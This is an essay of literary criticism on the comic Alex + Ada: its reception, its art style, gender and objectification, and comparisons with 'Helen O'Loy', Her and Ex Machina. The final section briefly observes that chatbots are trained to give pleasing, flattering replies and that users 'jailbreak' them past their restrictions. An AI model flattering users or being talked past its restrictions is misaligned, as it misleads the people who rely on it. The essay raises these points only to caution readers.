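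Comic Book Roundup's *Alex + Ada Complete*, which averages critics' scores, gives the series 8.5 out of 10 from 134 reviews. The first issue has the lowest average, 8.0 from 21 reviews, and the last has 9.0 from seven. The comic may have improved, but the reviewers also changed. Comic Book Roundup's *Alex + Ada #1* includes two reviews from the website Newsarama, with scores of 3 and 4. Without them, the first issue's average would have been about 8.5. Only a handful of critics were still reviewing the series at the end, and critics who dislike a comic rarely continue reviewing it for fifteen issues.

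At the end of 2014, The A.V. Club, Multiversity and Comicosity listed *Alex + Ada* among the year's best comics. Deadshirt put it in a top ten, while CBR placed it somewhere between 51st and 75th. The artist Leila del Duca approached Vaughn at New York Comic Con in 2015 because of the book, and the two later made the romance comic *Sleepless*.

### The quarrel over the drawing

Most of the complaints were about Luna's art. Newsarama called it "painfully plain". Comic Book Yeti's *ALEX + ADA, VOL. 1* repeated the phrase in 2018, though its reviewer wasn't really bothered by the plainness. IGN found the drawing slightly too simple but admired the six-panel page on which Alex squeezes Ada's earlobe and she opens one eye.

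Much of this plainness is deliberate. Luna told Reese that most comics go "shot-by-shot", with a new angle in almost every panel, whereas he likes to go "moment-by-moment", almost like an animation. On the first page Alex wakes up, and the first three panels are identical. Luna was working on a computer, so he could copy a panel, a background or a whole figure exactly, without the slight variations that always come with redrawing in pencil.

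Decompression was common in comics by then. To show how far it can go, Oppolzer cites a blogger's comparison of two tellings of Spider-Man's origin, which took 11 pages in 1962 and 135 in 2000. *Alex + Ada* is unusual because it combines the slow pace with no thought captions at all, so a raised eyebrow may be the only sign of what somebody is thinking. Readers have to judge Alex's mind from the outside, just as they judge Ada's. Oppolzer compares this to the imitation game, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation.

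Some critics thought this worked very well. AIPT noticed that a character might not move between two panels, and found that the stillness made readers hold their breath. Lloyd, in *Alex and Ada Volume 1 by Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn*, enjoyed the repeated images of Alex's friends taking in the sight of Ada. All About Romance said the bare beige house and the page showing Alex slowly waking up conveyed how boring his days were better than any commentary would have.

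The Slings and Arrows has the most thorough criticism of the art. Its reviewer found the figures posed and their expressions fixed, and thought Alex's stoic face was at odds with his emotional dialogue. The reviewer also compared the whole book to a stage, saying that nobody ever appears in a scene without speaking. That is an exaggeration, since All About Romance mentions pedestrians in the background.

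The complaint about pace is harder to dismiss. An early reviewer at Comic Addicts thought the first issue would read much better in a collection, but The Slings and Arrows' review of the whole story still called the pace "glacial". In the student newspaper The Peak, *Comic Connoisseur* (2015) criticized most of the dialogue as merely taking up space and said Alex seemed like background art in his own story, though it allowed that readers might connect with Ada.

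Defenders usually say the stiff drawing suits the subject. Hanover thinks Luna's people have always looked somewhat robotic, but that this helps here because readers can't easily tell humans from androids and have to take every character equally seriously. INDY Week similarly wrote that Ada's "uncanny-valley stillness" spreads through the whole book's style.

Oppolzer develops the idea with the opening of issue 3, where Alex's friends look Ada over. Every panel on the first page is the same. Emily doesn't move until the last panel of the second page, and Isabel is just as still. He points out that human actors play the robots in films, so the robots seem uncannily human from the start. Luna gets a similar effect by making the humans look mechanical.

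Luna gives humans and androids the same faces and postures but uses colour to keep them apart, so Oppolzer overstates a little when he says that the drawing removes any visual difference between people and X5s. He also observes that all the robots have blue eyes, and that Luna uses blue and white for the machine world throughout. Alex's house is brown, and his friends arrive in bright, mixed colours. Ada's red dress in issue 7 stands out partly because it breaks this scheme.

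A bigger difficulty with this defence is that Luna drew people stiffly before he had any androids to compare them with. He told SKTCHD that he found it strange to hear so often how well his art fitted this story, because apart from working digitally he had done almost nothing differently from his earlier books. The effect is still real, and Reese seems right that the style had found its most appropriate subject, but not every wooden figure can be read as a comment on humanity.

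Luna's drawing works best in the early issues, when Alex is depressed and Ada has no will of her own. By issue 11 they are in love, and Luna has to show it. CBR thought he was better at subtle feeling than at passion, and that the best romantic moments in that issue were small, such as their body language when Alex leaves for work.

### Isabel's objection

Ada is a gynoid, an android built to look like a woman, and her makers designed her body to appeal to as many buyers as possible. Katherine chose her for Alex to sleep with. In issue 3 the women discuss finding Ada something to wear, but her proportions are so perfect that nothing they own will fit. Isabel then asks whether X5s like Ada are "pretty much meant for sex", which everybody else is wondering too.

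Isabel is much angrier when she returns to the subject in issue 11. She tells Alex that Ada could be a model, is always available and will never gain weight, and says, "She'll still look twenty-four when you're seventy-seven." Isabel asks why any man would need a real woman if he could have an android like Ada.

Oppolzer writes that "Isabel has a point, but she also has a choice." He draws on the film scholar Sue Short, who argued in 2005 that popular culture already manufactures an ageless, hairless, fat-free woman in its pin-ups. On this view, magazine covers set women an artificial standard long before the X5 android went on sale. But Oppolzer also thinks Isabel is looking for a scapegoat to avoid facing some truths about her own life.

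Isabel's complaint that Ada is always available is out of date by the time she makes it. Ada has already walked out on Alex once, but Isabel doesn't know that Ada is sentient. Her complaint about age is much stronger. When Alex leaves prison in his early fifties, Ada has no reason to look any older than when he met her, so he ends up with a partner who looks half his age, as Isabel said he would.

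She is wrong to blame Ada, who didn't design herself. The company that made Ada's body and the people who buy such bodies, including Alex's grandmother, deserve more blame.

All About Romance disagrees that Luna draws Ada as a fantasy. Its reviewer found her body more believable than those of many human characters in comics. Ada's poses come from her character and don't display her to the reader, even in the sex scene, and the reviewer felt comfortable looking at her as a woman. This can be reconciled with Oppolzer's account, since the other characters talk about Ada as an ideal but Luna draws her with restraint, at least by the standards of American comics.

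The same reviewer remarks that Ada, with her straight black hair and almond-shaped eyes, would probably look East Asian if her eyes weren't blue. The reviewer doesn't pursue the point, but the obedient, sexually available East Asian woman is an old Western stereotype, and the resemblance would make Ada's design less innocent than the modest drawing suggests.

### From "Helen O'Loy" to Ada

Oppolzer's article, which the comics journal *Closure* published in 2019, is the fullest scholarly treatment of these questions. He took its title from "Helen O'Loy", a 1938 short story by Lester del Rey. Two bachelors, Dave and Phil, modify a household robot until she behaves like a woman. Helen learns about love from soap operas and tells Dave she loves him, but he lectures her for being foolish. Phil tells her that a man wants "flesh and blood, not rubber and metal", and she replies that she thinks of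 herself as a woman. Dave gives in only when Phil threatens to take her apart. The story describes her as a lovely bride who never loses her flair for cooking.

Oppolzer sees the marriage as a way of making Helen safe. Helen's sentience and superhuman strength make her a threat, which the story removes by presenting her as only a woman and putting her under a husband's control.

Oppolzer then turns to *Alex + Ada* and two films. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Caleb tests a robot, Ava. Oppolzer says all three works deliberately begin with an old, sexist arrangement: Samantha is programmed to fulfil Theodore's wishes, Ava's maker keeps her imprisoned in his house, and Ada is a birthday present. But the female machines soon outgrow the roles their makers gave them.

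Most of his evidence from the comic concerns which character is tested. In the old pattern a man examines an artificial woman, but here Ada learns to read Alex's body language and Alex has to show that he will commit himself to her. Alex is also a different sort of hero, an ordinary man getting over a break-up rather than an inventor or a soldier. Jacob is much closer to the traditional kind, confronting threats directly and using violence on what he doesn't understand, and the comic presents him as wrong.

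Following Thomas Lamarre, a scholar of Japanese animation, Oppolzer says that a story about a nonhuman woman contains two relationships, one between a man and a woman and another between a human and a nonhuman. His best point is that *Alex + Ada* keeps them as separate as possible, because Ada has to become a person before she can become a girlfriend. "Helen O'Loy" combines them, because Helen finally wins acceptance by being a good wife.

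The endings fit his argument less neatly. Samantha leaves Theodore, and Ava escapes and leaves Caleb locked in, but Ada goes back to the man who received her as a present and is with him on the last page. Judged by her ending alone, she is closer to Helen than to Ava or Samantha. The case for her therefore depends on the middle of the story, where she tells Alex what she wants, is refused, and leaves. Helen never does anything like that. Ada's departure is good evidence that she no longer lives on the terms under which Alex got her, though the FBI's pursuit makes her return less free.

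### Whether a man has to wake her

Hanover, writing in 2016, reads Ada's struggle as a comment on the objectification of women. He thinks the comics Luna made with his brother often showed little understanding of the difficulties women face, and credits Vaughn with much of the improvement. In his view the comic, like *Her* and *Ex Machina*, argues for a woman's right to choose her own path and rejects the idea that she needs a man to "wake her up".

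The second half of that claim is hard to accept, because Alex does have Ada woken up. The plot resembles *Sleeping Beauty*, with a hacker doing the waking. Comic Book Yeti made this objection in 2018 and also criticized the comic for having a depressed, straight white man as its lead.

The objection is also about whose story this is, however independent Ada later becomes. She can't want anything for the first four issues, a quarter of the series, so until then readers see her through Alex's wishes. Luna and Vaughn could have avoided this by starting with an android who was already sentient, such as Franklin, who unlocks her. But they would have lost the best thing in the book, the contrast between the locked Ada and the woman she becomes.

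Luna told Graphic Policy that he thought people usually picture robots as male, and Vaughn admitted that Otto had always been male to her. But she distinguished being female from being feminine. She said a program seems feminine either because its creator has put their own idea of femininity into it or because a user reads femininity into its behavior, and that a program would have to learn what "feminine" meant before it could learn to be feminine.

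Vaughn's answer raises the question of whether Ada's taste for the red dress is her own. Oppolzer takes the dress as a sign of her growing humanity, since she has stopped wearing purely functional clothes and is dressing up for an occasion. But a company designed her to please men, and it might have designed her taste in dresses along with her measurements. Readers can't tell from the comic. Human women also learn what is feminine from other people, and few would say that their taste in clothes is therefore not their own. Ada's case is worse mainly because one company did so much of the teaching and had something to sell.

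The interviewer also asked what would have changed if Alex had been the robot and Ada the human. Vaughn thought the main events would stay the same, but the relationship would be different because women experience society differently. Luna agreed, but wondered how well such a comic would have sold.

The book already contains a version of this swap in Katherine and Daniel, whose sex life is a running joke. Readers probably wouldn't laugh as easily at a rich old man who called his granddaughter to talk about sleeping with a locked gynoid. As Vaughn said, the plot might well work with the genders reversed, but at least some of the comedy would be lost.

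### Rereading the comic after chatbots

When the comic came out, reviewers connected it with the gadgets of the day. Paste's *Alex + Ada #1 by Jonathan Luna & Sarah Vaughn* described it as a story about people staring at screens, and said it had nothing very profound to add to decades of similar ones. INDY Week was more enthusiastic and found the story timely because people had just got used to Siri, Apple's talking assistant. Both reviews treated a machine that could keep someone company as something still in the future.

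People now turn to chatbots for company, so a young reader today might be surprised that Alex finds the idea of a synthetic girlfriend so strange.

In November 2025 Greenhalgh reread the series, which he had first read years earlier, and wrote that generative AI had "kind of ruined" what it could be. He thought the plot would have been standard science fiction four years before, with its lonely people and flattering robots, a true intelligence waiting for someone to unlock it, and robot rights in a sceptical society. Now it felt to him like an allegory for the most deluded kind of AI advocacy, though he admitted that it was unfair to hold this against a story that came first. In his review of *Alex + Ada, Volume 2* the same day, he raised his rating from three hearts to four, saying that it wasn't a terrible story once he got over the premise.

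The comic largely supports Greenhalgh's objection to flattering companions. The locked Ada always says yes, as the companions he dislikes do, and Alex finds her so unsatisfying that he tries to send her back.

His complaint about the hidden mind is stronger. Alex suspects there is more to his companion than she shows, finds strangers online who tell him he is right, and pays one of them to release her. In the comic they are right, and Luna and Vaughn give readers evidence of Ada's sentience that Alex doesn't have. She looks at the mark on her wrist at night, when no one is watching, and she has a dream of her own.

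A person talking to a chatbot has nothing comparable. Nearly everything the user knows about it comes from its replies, and its developers have trained it to give replies that people like. A chatbot that says it has feelings, or that somebody has locked it up, may only be producing the kind of sentence that fits the conversation. Oppolzer uses the word "jailbreaking" for what Franklin does to Ada. Some users do talk a chatbot past its restrictions and call that jailbreaking too, but it doesn't show that the chatbot feels anything.

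Oppolzer had already warned about this in his article. He cites the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who built the sociable robot Kismet, on people's habit of treating complicated machines as if they had minds. He adds that the habit is bound to grow stronger where there is personal or sexual interest from the start. That describes Alex in issue 1 very well. Alex turns out to be right about Ada, but he was lonely and attracted to her, and would have been tempted to believe she had a mind anyway.

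The comic is a poor guide to whether a particular machine is sentient, because its readers already know that Ada is. This matters much less to its main argument, which is about how people should treat a sentient machine if they ever have one. Jacob and the Attorney General are wrong about Ada because she is sentient, and a reader can agree with that while believing that no chatbot of 2026 is anything like her. Greenhalgh's irritation is still easy to understand. In 2013 only a fictional character could insist that his android was really alive, but by 2025 Greenhalgh had heard real people say it about software.
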